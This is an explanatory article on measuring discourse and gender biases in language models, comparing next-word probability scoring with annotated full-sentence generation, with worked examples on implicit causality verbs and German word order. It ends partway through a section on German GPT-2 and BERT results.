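# Measuring bias in language models: next-word probabilities compared with complete, annotated continuations

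## What kind of bias is being measured, and what are the two methods?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Given the sentence beginning "Mary fascinated Peter because", it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The two most important words here are "she", which would normally make the explanation about Mary, and "he", which would make it about Peter. People who finish such sentences in experiments mostly write about the person in Mary's position. To find out whether a model has the same preference, a researcher can compare the probabilities of "she" and "he". Alternatively, the researcher can let the model finish the sentence, repeat this with many names and verbs, and count how often the explanation is about the person in each position.

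*Probability scoring* compares the probabilities of competing words or sentences without letting the model write anything. In *full-sentence generation*, the model completes a given beginning (the prompt), and the text it adds is called a continuation. A person or a program must then label each continuation, for instance by who its subject is, which is called *annotation*. Both methods work just as well on a prompt such as "The nurse said that", where a preference for "she" or "he" concerns the link between an occupation and a gender.

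The two methods can give different answers, even though a model uses its next-word probabilities to generate sentences. Knowing how a model generates text helps explain why.

### From probabilities to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the prediction step with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the word after it. If it picks "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program repeats these steps, so each choice depends on the prompt and on the words generated so far. A rule for choosing the next word is called a decoding method, and picking at random according to the probabilities (sampling)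 is one such method.

The units in these lists are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while German tokens tend to be smaller. According to the textbook, a 12-word German title by Einstein contains 27 tokens, three of them for the word "Trägheit" (inertia). A first name may also take several tokens, and then the probability of the next token is not the probability that the model will write the whole name.

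In its simplest form, probability scoring uses only the list of next-word probabilities at the end of the prompt, while full-sentence generation uses a new list for each word, which depends on the words already drawn.

Researchers have applied both methods to sentences like the one about Mary and Peter. Zarrieß, Gröner and colleagues, in *This isn’t the bias you’re looking for*, compared how likely two German models were to continue the prompt with "er" (he) or "sie" (she). Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs*, instead had ten models write 6,080 continuations each and annotated them with a program, partly because the subject of a German clause need not come straight after "because". Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, combined the two methods on a single model: they measured how unexpected the competing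 pronouns were for the model, then checked whether the explanations it wrote made sense. Sieker, Bott and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Bias*, also looked past the next word and examined the quality of whole continuations.

### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" can be used neutrally or as a criticism, and Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, argue that switching between the two senses has confused the debate about algorithms. They settle on a neutral sense, deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or social. A slightly different neutral sense is more convenient for measuring language models: a bias is a systematic preference, one that recurs across many prompts. In the case of Mary and Peter, people systematically prefer to mention Mary, so a model that copies them has a bias in this second sense but does not deviate from the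 human standard. Researchers can measure the preference first and then judge it against a standard.

A discourse bias is a preference in how people or models continue a text. It may be a preference for mentioning one of two people next (a coreference bias) or for one kind of link between clauses, such as an explanation (a coherence bias). Human behaviour is the standard here, so Zarrieß and colleagues treat the human-like preference as desirable in a model, in contrast to undesired social biases. A model that continued this sentence by writing about Mary and Peter equally often would be wrong, because people write about one of them more often.

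Social bias is measured against a norm. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define it as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural imbalances of power. They stress that the term is normative and depends on context and culture. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) uses the same definition and divides the common measures into those that use token probabilities and those that use generated text.

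The usual norm is some form of equal treatment. Gallegos and colleagues write it as an inequality: choose an outcome M, compute it for two groups G and G′, and require that

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For "The nurse said that", M could be the probability of the pronoun that goes with each gender. It could equally be the share of finished texts in which the nurse is a woman or a man. The inequality leaves that choice open, and with it the choice between the two methods.

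A model's most likely pronoun for one occupation may not reflect a stereotype about that occupation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for a range of occupations in ten models. For "accountant", eight models favour "he", one "she" and one "they"; for "cashier", five favour "he", four "she" and one "they". The model that favours "she" for accountants, a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, also favours "she" for architects, bakers and brokers. This looks like a general leaning towards "she", so the result for "accountant" is weak evidence of a stereotype about accountants.

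A continuation can also give a character a different gender from the one an early pronoun suggested. In an experiment from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a story that began with "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but some made the nurse a woman, typically by introducing a new male character who meets her at work. Counting "his" and "her" at the start of the story would miss this.

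Bias can also be measured against real-world statistics instead of equal treatment. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the OLMo 3 model write stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A second model labelled the gender in each story, and the researchers compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The stories contained more women than the workforce does, except in the most heavily male occupations. Further training of the base model (the version that has only learned to predict text) strengthened this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female label were 3.14 times those of the base model.

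Whether this counts as a bias against anyone depends on the standard used for comparison. Suppose 30% of the workers in an occupation are women, and a model makes half of its characters in that occupation women. The model matches parity, but its share of women is 20 percentage points higher than the workforce's. Refining the measurement cannot settle which standard to use.

### Implicit causality and the human data

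The standard for Mary and Peter comes from psycholinguistics, which has studied verbs of this kind since the early 1970s. Many verbs that link two people make an explanation of the event more likely to focus on one of them, a tendency called implicit causality. With fascinate-type verbs, such as "annoy", the subject causes the feeling and the object has it. With admire-type verbs, such as "fear", the roles are reversed. After "because", people tend to write about whoever caused the feeling, as in "Mary fascinated Peter because she was clever" and "Mary admired Peter because he danced well". After "and so", they tend to write about whoever has the feeling, as in "Mary fascinated Peter, and so he asked to interview her". This second tendency is called implicit consequentiality.

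Pickering and Majid stress in *What are implicit causality and consequentiality?* that both notions are probabilistic, so they describe tendencies and not rules. "Mary fascinated Peter because he likes clever people" is a good sentence, but of a less common kind. A continuation is bias-congruent if it mentions the person whom human participants usually mention. This one is not bias-congruent, because it mentions Peter and participants usually mention Mary.

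Solstad and Bott (2022), in *On the nature of implicit causality and consequentiality*, measured the strength of both tendencies in German. They selected 20 fascinate-type and 20 admire-type verbs. Each prompt consisted of a name, a verb, a second name, and either "weil" (because) or "sodass" (and so), as in "Maria faszinierte Peter, weil". Both connectives open a subordinate clause that typically begins with a pronoun, which keeps the two halves of the experiment parallel. Each of 52 participants completed 40 prompts, giving 2,080 continuations. Annotators marked by hand whether each continuation made sense and whether it referred back to the subject, the object, both or neither. The analysis included only continuations that referred to exactly one of the two people.

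In German, "Maria faszinierte Peter" can also mean that Peter fascinated Maria. Solstad and Bott therefore coded how participants understood the prompt, and in more than 95% of cases they took the first name as the subject.

The share of continuations about the subject came out as follows:

| | after "weil" (because) | after "sodass" (and so) |
|---|---|---|
| fascinate-type verbs | 87.4% | 4.8% |
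| admire-type verbs | 4.0% | 77.9% |

Verbs with a high subject share after "weil" tend to have a low one after "sodass". The correlation between the two shares is r = −.94 across 39 verbs (Solstad and Bott left out one verb, "gefallen", to please). A value of −1 would mean that the two shares lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. Because the verbs form two tight clusters, the correlation probably reflects the distance between the clusters more than differences among the verbs within them.

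Not every verb behaves like this. *Implicit causality and consequentiality of action verbs* (2023) explains that after "praise", people tend to refer to the verb's object with both connectives, as in "Peter praised Mary because she had done well" and "Peter praised Mary, and so she was proud." The article also argues that the two tendencies have different sources. On this account, verbs like "fascinate" and "praise" leave the cause of the event unspecified, and an explanation supplies it. A consequence only continues from where the event ended. With psychological verbs, the missing cause concerns one person and the resulting state concerns the other, so people tend to refer to a different person after each connective.

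The human bias reverses between the two verb types and between the two connectives, which makes it useful for testing models because a crude preference cannot reproduce it. A model that always favoured the object would match the human bias for admire-type verbs after "weil" and for fascinate-type verbs after "sodass", but would do badly on the other two combinations. People wrote about the subject of admire-type verbs after "sodass" in about 78% of cases, so a model that did so every time would be more biased than people are.

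### Why one man and one woman

Experimenters nearly always pair a male name with a female one so that the pronoun shows which person is meant. In "Mary fascinated Anna because she", the pronoun could refer to either woman, and neither a probability nor a quick look at the continuation would reveal which. If Peter replaces Anna, "she" refers to Mary and "he" to Peter.

Because the two names differ in gender, gender can affect a measurement that was supposed to be about verbs. A model that generally gives "he" a higher probability would appear biased towards the subject in "Peter fascinated Mary because" and towards the object in "Mary fascinated Peter because". Solstad and Bott therefore used both orders. The swap made little difference to their participants, who, for fascinate-type verbs after "weil", wrote about a male subject in 88.5% of cases and about a female subject in 86.2%. But Zarrieß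 and colleagues point to an earlier English study by Ferstl and colleagues, in which continuations after "because" leaned towards men, and male participants were more likely to attribute the cause to the man.

Models can react far more strongly. When Zarrieß and colleagues tested a German version of GPT-2 on prompts of the same type with first names, it gave the subject's pronoun the higher probability in 0.8% of prompts with a male subject and 39.6% of those with a female subject. Averaging the two orders would hide this gap of almost 39 points. Part of the gap may be unrelated to gender, because "sie" also means "they" in German.

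### What each method answers

Suppose that after "Mary fascinated Peter because" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.20 (these numbers are invented). Probability scoring finds a preference for Mary, because "she" gets 60% of the probability on the two pronouns. It ignores the remaining 0.50, which belongs to other openings, such as "of", "the" or a name. Now suppose the model completes the sentence many times by sampling, and three quarters of the sentences with these other openings are about Peter and the rest about Mary. Then 30% plus a quarter of 50%, or 42.5%, of all the finished sentences are about Mary, and 57.5% are about Peter. The finished sentences therefore show a preference for Peter, even though neither measurement contains an error.

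In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) analysed why the two methods diverge on a related task, which tests whether a model uses the right pronoun for someone whose pronoun the prompt has already given. The methods can disagree because sampling does not always pick the most probable token. If a model gives one pronoun a probability of 60% and another 40%, a score that records only the more probable pronoun will always record the first, but the second will appear in about four out of ten sampled texts. They can also disagree when researchers score a ready-made sentence, because the model may be unlikely to generate the words that follow the pronoun. In tests on six models, the two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of instances.

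A pronoun comparison can therefore replace a count of finished sentences only under further assumptions. The model must nearly always continue with one of the two pronouns, or its continuations that start with other words must refer to the two people in the same proportion as the pronouns do. Each pronoun must refer to the person the researcher has in mind. The decoding method must preserve the model's probabilities, and the researcher must record the proportions, not only which pronoun is more likely. When these assumptions fail, the two methods measure different things. Probability scoring measures which word the model favours at one point in a text, while full-sentence generation measures whom the model ends up writing about under a particular decoding method.

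## How is a preference calculated from next-word probabilities?

Probability scoring starts with a single run of the model on a prompt such as "Mary fascinated Peter because". The model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, give the formula for the conversion:

P(w | prompt) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v),

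where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. "She" therefore competes for probability with every other token, and not only with "he". The researcher looks up the two pronouns in the resulting list and compares them.

### Four ways to compare two probabilities

In the invented example from the previous section, "she" had a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.20. Four common scores for such a pair are the difference P(she) − P(he), called the gap below; the ratio P(she)/P(he); the normalised share P(she)/(P(she) + P(he)); and the difference in surprisal. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, −log P(w | prompt), so an improbable word has a high surprisal. The table adds a second invented prompt, after which both pronouns are a tenth as likely.

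| | P(she) | P(he) | gap | ratio | share | surprisal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first prompt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| second prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The ratio, the share and the surprisal difference contain the same information about a single prompt. The surprisal of "he" minus that of "she" is simply the logarithm of the ratio (0.41 with natural logarithms, 0.58 in bits), and the share is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. The gap also depends on how likely the model is to continue with either pronoun at all:

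P(she) − P(he) = (P(she) + P(he)) × (2 × share − 1).

This matters in practice. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, put a long list of professions into 17 templates, such as "The … said that", and compared "he" with "she" in GPT-2 models. Four of their templates show the problem (the gap here is the absolute difference, averaged over professions):

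| template | gap | ratio he/she |
|---|---|---|
| The … wanted that | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| The … slept because | 0.132 | 1.90 |
| The … yelled that | 0.100 | 2.27 |
| The … yelled because | 0.136 | 2.18 |

"Slept because" is 22 times as biased as "wanted that" when judged by the gap, but slightly less biased when judged by the ratio. The scores disagree because English speakers rarely write "The baker wanted that he", so both pronouns have very low probabilities there, which keeps the gap between them small. Which of the two "yelled" templates is more biased also depends on the score.

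Alnegheimish and colleagues say that templates ending in "because" show more bias than those ending in "that". The gap, averaged over the templates, is about 2.6 times as large after "because", but the ratio is only 11% higher. Most of the contrast therefore seems to reflect how often a pronoun follows "because" rather than gender.

The gap is the right score for finding out how much more often the model will write "he" than "she" at this point in the text. The share is better for comparing prompts that differ in how likely a pronoun is to come next. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, chose the share because raw log-probabilities were noisier, with occasional spikes in tokens that are not pronouns. They also added up the forms of each pronoun ("he", "him", "his", "himself") and included "they", since a share based only on "he" and "she" would miss a general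 shift towards "they".

Averaging ratios across professions can show a preference even when the individual preferences cancel out. Suppose the ratio he/she is 4 for one profession and 1/4 for another. The two preferences are equally strong and opposite, and the average share is 0.5, but the average ratio is about 2.1, which looks like a preference for "he". The logarithms of the two ratios average to zero, which is a good reason to average surprisal differences instead of ratios.

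### Correcting for a pronoun's general frequency

To separate a model's general leaning towards one pronoun from an association with an occupation, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction for BERT, a model that fills in blanks and uses the words on both sides. It has four steps:

1. Give the model "___ is a programmer" and read the probability of "he" in the blank (p_target).
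2. Blank out the profession as well, "___ is a ___", and read the probability of "he" in the first blank again (p_prior).
3. Compute log(p_target / p_prior).
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the two results.

Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 with the profession and 0.50 without it, while "she" has 0.20 and 0.10 (again invented). With the profession, "he" is three times as likely as "she", so the uncorrected score favours "he". But the word "programmer" doubles the probability of "she" and raises that of "he" by only a fifth, so the corrected score is log 1.2 − log 2 = −0.51, which favours "she". Both scores are correct, but the uncorrected one measures which pronoun the model is more likely to use in the sentence, while the corrected one measures how the profession changes the model's usual preference. The uncorrected score is more suitable for someone worried that a model's programmers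 will nearly all be men, because the model's general preference for "he" contributes to that outcome.

The correction also depends on the baseline. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles in a set of well-paid public-sector jobs more strongly with "he" than with "she". It did the same for 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. The similar results for opposite lists suggest that the correction did not fully remove a general preference for "he", perhaps because a sentence with two blanks is a poor substitute for an ordinary sentence.

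Models that read only from left to right need a different baseline, such as a neutral word in place of the profession. When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the profession with "person", between 56% and 77% of the average gap remained, depending on the size of the GPT-2 model. Much of the gap measured with the templates was therefore not due to the profession.

### The wording of the prompt

Alnegheimish and colleagues also built longer prompts from Wikipedia sentences that describe a profession, such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where". The average gap fell from 0.14–0.18 with the short templates to 0.04–0.06. They attribute the drop to the richer context, which lets the model rely on more than its default pronoun. Another possible reason is that a pronoun is less likely after "where" than after "because", which alone would shrink the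 gap.

Small edits to a template can change the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies by hand without changing their meaning. Across four tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase.

Gao and Kreiss varied how obvious a prompt's purpose was. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by a physical attribute, and another version replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". They also compared prompts with and without an explicit instruction. In most of the six models they tested, such changes moved about half of the probability shared by "he", "she" and "they" from one pronoun to another, usually away from "he" and towards "they". A pronoun score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the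 model, and a study that uses only one template can't show whether its scores would hold for other wordings.

### When only the winner counts

Some studies record only which pronoun is more probable after each prompt. Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, did this for implicit causality. They made 200 variants of the prompt for each verb, with different names and both gender orders, and counted the variants in which the subject's pronoun was more probable (s) and those in which the object's was (o). The verb's score was

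bias = 100 × (s − o) / (s + o),

which runs from −100 (always the object) to 100 (always the subject).

Ferstl and colleagues used the same formula for human participants, but their s and o counted continuations that people had written. Suppose that in all 200 variants, a model assigns the subject's pronoun 51% of the two pronouns' combined probability. The subject's pronoun is always the more probable one, so the verb scores 100. If the model instead sampled one of the two pronouns for each variant according to these probabilities, the expected score would be 2. Comparing the model's 100 with a human 100 would therefore treat a barely detectable preference as an absolute one.

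Recording only which option is more probable can also hide differences in the strength of the preference. In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) applied Kurita's correction to models of different sizes and reported both the percentage of occupations for which the model favoured the stereotypical pronoun and the average size of the preference. The percentage was the same for the two sizes of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, but the larger model had stronger preferences on average.

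The size of a probability is useful only if it reflects the strength of a stereotype. Sabir and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with human judgements of whether a sentence leaned towards a male or a female stereotype. In a well-calibrated model, pronouns with a probability of 0.8 would match the human label about 80% of the time. On sentences that ended with the pronoun, the average deviation from this ideal was 7.6 percentage points for GPT-J and 32.7 for Gemma-2-9B. The annotators agreed only moderately on these sentences, so the labels are not a firm standard, but the same probability in two models need not reflect a stereotype of the same strength.

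### Names and whole sentences

"He" and "she" are usually single tokens in English models, but many names consist of more than one. The probability of a two-token name is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first. The name's surprisal is the sum of the two tokens' surprisals.

For words of several tokens, some papers use a single token's surprisal instead of the sum. *When Context Misleads* (2026) uses that of the first token, while *Light or Full Verb?* (2026) uses the highest among the tokens. Another option is to take the average, which is called length normalisation. The choice can change the result. In an invented example, one name is a single token with a probability of 0.05, and the other consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, so its total probability is 0.02.

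| surprisal by | one-token name | two-token name | apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 3.00 | 3.91 | one-token name |
| average | 3.00 | 1.96 | two-token name |
| first token | 3.00 | 2.30 | two-token name |
| highest token | 3.00 | 2.30 | two-token name |

Only the sum reflects that the model is more likely to write the one-token name. The first token's probability is especially misleading when several names share that token, because it then covers all of them.

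Researchers can score whole sentences in the same way, by adding up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. Length normalisation is better justified here, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer sentences nearly always score lower, regardless of content. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but the result no longer measures how likely the model is to produce the sentence. If the two versions have the same number of tokens, the division does not change which one scores higher.

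Whole-sentence scoring is necessary when the evidence comes after the pronoun. In "John praised Mary because she had done well", a left-to-right model assigns a probability to "she" before it reaches "had done well". Kementchedjhieva and colleagues therefore scored the complete sentence once with "he" and once with "she". The difference in total log-probability between two such versions has two parts, the preference for the pronoun and the preference for the ending given that pronoun. A model may favour "he" after "because" and still give the version with "she" the higher total, because the ending fits Mary better. (Kementchedjhieva and colleagues averaged the token probabilities themselves, without logarithms, which makes the score less sensitive to a single very improbable word.)

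### The English studies of implicit causality

Between 2020 and 2023, four studies applied these scores to English implicit causality and came to different conclusions.

Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, tested the large version of GPT-2 and another model, Transformer-XL. They used 20 verbs whose implicit causality favours the subject, such as "aggravate", and 20 whose implicit causality favours the object, such as "praise". Each verb appeared with 12 pairs of people in both orders, followed by a full stop, "because" or "and as a result". The score was the normalised share of the subject's pronoun. GPT-2's averages were:

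| | full stop | because | and as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aggravate" verbs | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| "praise" verbs | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

After "because", GPT-2's results for the two groups of verbs differed by 21 points, in the same direction as people's. But people refer to the subject of "aggravate" verbs in about 85% of cases, well above GPT-2's 63%. After a full stop, GPT-2's difference between the groups was in the opposite direction to people's. Transformer-XL showed a smaller difference after "because" and none after a full stop. Upadhye and colleagues concluded that the models' predictions mostly did not resemble people's.

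Davis and van Schijndel (2020), in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models*, judged GPT-2 more favourably. They combined 246 verbs with 14 pairs of nouns such as "man" and "woman", in both orders, to make 6,888 prompts. They measured surprisal, which correlates with how hard a word is for people to process. In the largest version of GPT-2, a pronoun of either gender had lower surprisal when it referred to the noun, subject or object, that the verb biases people towards. In Transformer-XL, the verb affected only pronouns that referred to the subject. In 25 smaller models of an older design (LSTMs), the effect was so slight that Davis and van Schijndel dismissed it as spurious. All three kinds of model also had a general gender preference, towards "she" in GPT-2 and towards "he" in the others.

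Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested 305 verbs, and their win-based scores for GPT and the medium-sized GPT-2 correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.22 for both). GPT-2 favoured the object after almost every verb. Subtracting each pronoun's average probability in comparable prompts raised the correlation to 0.38 for GPT-2 but only to 0.23 for GPT. BERT and similar models did much better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.72 before the correction, but they were tested on a different prompt, "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax", where "dax" is a made-up noun. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of model. The internal representations of the verbs also contained information that was missing from the pronoun probabilities, since a regression that predicted the human scores from these representations reached correlations of 0.67 for GPT and 0.49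 for GPT-2.

Huynh and colleagues returned to the 6,888 prompts and counted how often GPT-2 gave the lower surprisal to the pronoun that matched the human bias. For the verbs with the strongest object bias, it did so in 80% of prompts with either gender order. For those with the strongest subject bias, it did so in 75% of prompts with a male subject but only 49% of those with a female one. Put differently, replacing a strongly object-biased verb with a strongly subject-biased one raised the share of wins for the subject's pronoun by 55 points if the subject was male and by 29 if she was female. The surprisal differences followed the human scores more closely for frequent verbs. (People who rated GPT-2's finished explanations often found them poor.)

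These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Davis and van Schijndel looked for any reliable effect of the verb, and a difference between 63% and 42% meets that standard. It falls short for Upadhye and colleagues, who expected an effect of roughly human size. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested whether the models ranked hundreds of verbs as people do, which is harder than separating two groups of verbs chosen for their contrast. The studies also used different sizes of GPT-2, and only one of them subtracted the general preferences for a gender or for the object, which can hide the effect of a verb. Kankowski and colleagues recount that Davis and van Schijndel made a similar argument in 2021, and that further training aimed at the competing preferences brought their models closer to people.

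These results don't show that language models in general have weak implicit-causality biases. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT completed sentences with a pronoun for the object in 95% of cases after admire-type verbs and in none after fascinate-type verbs. These figures come from finished sentences, so both the method and the model changed. But *Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models*, by Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, kept the method constant and still found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to behave more like people. This suggests that the models account for much of the change.

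### Precision and cost

For a given prompt, a pronoun score is exact, and anyone with the same model and software can reproduce it, apart from tiny rounding differences. Calculating it takes one run of the model, whereas generating a sentence takes a run for every token. Because the calculation requires access to the model's probabilities, most of these studies use models that researchers can download.

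*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates how much precision researchers gain on test questions by reading probabilities instead of sampling answers, and the same arithmetic applies to pronouns. Suppose the share of "she" varies evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. If the researcher samples one pronoun per prompt, the variance of the results is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from real differences between prompts and 1/6 from random sampling. Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling variance, which cuts the total by two thirds. Making the model always choose its most probable token also removes the sampling variance, but it turns every share into 0 or 1, so the total is again 1/4. Neither approach removes the differences between prompts, so a study still needs many prompts.

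Reading probabilities directly helps most when a preference is weak. If a model gives "she" 52% of the two pronouns' combined probability, a researcher can read that figure from a single run. A researcher who counts sampled pronouns instead needs about 2,500 of them before the two extra percentage points equal twice the standard error. Such precision can also make a trivial difference look like a finding. The effect that Davis and van Schijndel dismissed in their LSTMs was 0.02 bits, so the verb raised the pronoun's probability by about 1.4%, for instance from 0.300 to 0.304.

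## Why can the next word mislead in German and other languages with flexible word order?

Even an exact pronoun score measures the wrong thing if the word after "because" doesn't show whom the explanation is about. In English it usually does. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues report that people began 94.2% of their continuations in Ferstl's English study with "he" or "she", and that GPT and GPT-2 ranked one of the two as the most likely next word after at least 99% of prompts. The next word is less reliable in German, where speakers have more freedom in ordering a clause, and in Spanish and Italian, where they usually leave out the subject pronoun.

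### Subjects that come late

Someone could complete "Maria faszinierte Peter, weil" as follows:

| weil | ihn | Maria | an | seine | Schwester | erinnerte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| because | him | Maria | of | his | sister | reminded |

In English, this is "because Maria reminded him of his sister". The subject is Maria, but the first word, "ihn", is the object and refers to Peter. Comparing P(er) with P(sie) leaves out this sentence, even though the sentence is evidence of a preference for Maria. Finding the subject requires looking past the first word, in this case by one word, which is partly why Kankowski and colleagues generated whole sentences.

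German has different forms for "he" (er) and "him" (ihn), so speakers can often change the word order without changing the meaning. If both people appear as pronouns, the subject normally comes first, as in "weil sie ihn an seine Schwester erinnerte", so the first word usually shows which person is the subject. The order varies when the subject is a name or a noun phrase.

In *How free is the position of German object pronouns?*, Bader (2023) analysed 4,322 sentences of web text and found that the object pronoun came before the noun subject in 49% of sentences with an animate subject and 85% of those with an inanimate one. One of his examples has the same connective as the consequence prompts, in a variant spelling: "so dass ihn der Detektiv einholen und festhalten konnte" (so that the detective could catch and detain him). In an experiment with fascinate-type verbs, participants read a sentence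 such as "The grandpa impressed the grandson" in German, then restated it after "The grandson said that". With short animate subjects, they put "ihn" before the subject half the time. But the task encouraged them to use a noun as the subject, whereas people explaining why Maria fascinated Peter can simply write "sie".

The share also depends on the kind of text. Heylen and Speelman, in *A corpus-based analysis of word order variation*, found the object pronoun first in 889 of 995 newspaper clauses with a noun subject (89%). They cite earlier figures of 75% for a mixed corpus and 62% for literary texts. Their own count includes main clauses and reflexive pronouns, so it doesn't apply directly to clauses with "weil".

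When the subject is inanimate, the right classification isn't obvious. In "weil ihn ihre Stimme beeindruckte" (because her voice impressed him), the first word after "weil" refers to Peter and the subject is a voice, but the explanation concerns something about Maria. Researchers have to decide how to classify such sentences before measuring anything. In the calculation below, a sentence counts for Maria only if she is its subject.

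### Other sources of error

"Sie" can mean "she", "they", "her" or "them". All four can follow "Maria faszinierte Peter, weil":

| continuation | translation | meaning of "sie" | subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| sie klug war | she was clever | she | Maria |
| sie beide gern tanzten | they both liked dancing | they | both |
| sie Peter an ihren Bruder erinnerte | Peter reminded her of her brother | her | Peter |
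| sie ein Freund einander vorgestellt hatte | a friend had introduced them to each other | them | the friend |

A pronoun score counts all four continuations toward Maria. The third can also mean that Maria reminded Peter of her brother, so the subject is ambiguous even in the complete sentence. Because the verb comes last in a German subordinate clause, it can be unclear whether the pronoun means "she" or "they" until the final word, "war" (was) or "waren" (were).

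"Er" (he) is always singular and always a subject, whereas "sie" can mean "she", "her" or "they". This ambiguity raises the next-word probability for whichever of the two people is a woman, which can look like a gender preference.

Grammatical gender also complicates measurements of social bias. "Die Person" (the person) is feminine and "der Mensch" (the human being) is masculine, whatever the gender of the individual. A high probability of "sie" after a sentence about "die Person" may therefore show only that the model follows German grammar. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that these nouns also affect finished texts. They asked eight models to describe a person without giving any stereotypical detail. The described person's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in 53% to 80% of the classifiable texts, depending on the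 model.

Names of several tokens are also hard to score, which matters whenever the model repeats "Maria" instead of using a pronoun.

The prompt can also be ambiguous, although Solstad and Bott's participants rarely took the first name as the object. Bader and Portele found the object before the subject in 18% of the corpus sentences whose object was a definite noun phrase, so models encounter this order in ordinary text. Suppose people write about the person who causes the feeling in 87% of cases. The share of explanations about the first name would fall from 87% to 83% if 5% of readings were object-first, and to 74% if 18% were. Misreadings on this scale would weaken the measured preference without reversing it.

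### From the next word to the subject

The quantity of interest is the probability that the model writes a continuation with a given subject. Let c be the prompt, y a complete continuation and S its subject. If the model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, then

P(S = Maria | c) = Σ P(y | c), summed over all continuations y whose subject is Maria.

Grouping the continuations by their first word w gives

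P(S = Maria | c) = Σ_w P(w | c) × P(S = Maria | c, w).

The list of next-word probabilities gives the first factor but not the second, which is the share of continuations beginning with w that have Maria as their subject. A pronoun score in effect sets this share to 1 for "sie" and 0 for "er", and leaves out all other words.

In the following invented example, "er" has a probability of 0.32, "sie" 0.28 and all other words together 0.40:

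| first word | Maria is the subject | Peter is the subject | both or neither | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| er | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| sie | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| other words | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| all | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

The pronoun score gives Maria 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.32), or 47%, so the model appears to prefer Peter. But Maria's share of the finished sentences about one of the two is 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.40), or 53%.

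Two errors partly cancel here. Maria's score includes some sentences that are not about her, because "sie" is ambiguous, and omits many that are. Correcting only the first error would lower her share to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.34), or 41%, which is further from the true value than the original score.

The example also shows that pronoun probabilities provide little information when other words are common. If we knew nothing about the sentences that make up the remaining 0.40 of the probability, Maria's share could be anywhere from 24% to 65%. If other words had only 5.8% of the probability, as in the English human data, and the pronouns were unambiguous, a pronoun share of 47% would mean an overall share between 44% and 50%.

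### The German GPT-2 and BERT results

Zarrieß and colleagues compared "er" and "sie" in German versions of GPT-2 and BERT. They used Solstad and Bott's 40 verbs and two connectives to make 100 prompts per verb, half of them with a male subject. Some prompts had first names, as in "Peter langweilte Marie, sodass" (Peter bored Marie, and so). Others had titles and surnames, as in "Frau Müller sorgte sich um Herrn Schmidt, weil" (Ms Müller was worried about Mr Schmidt, because).

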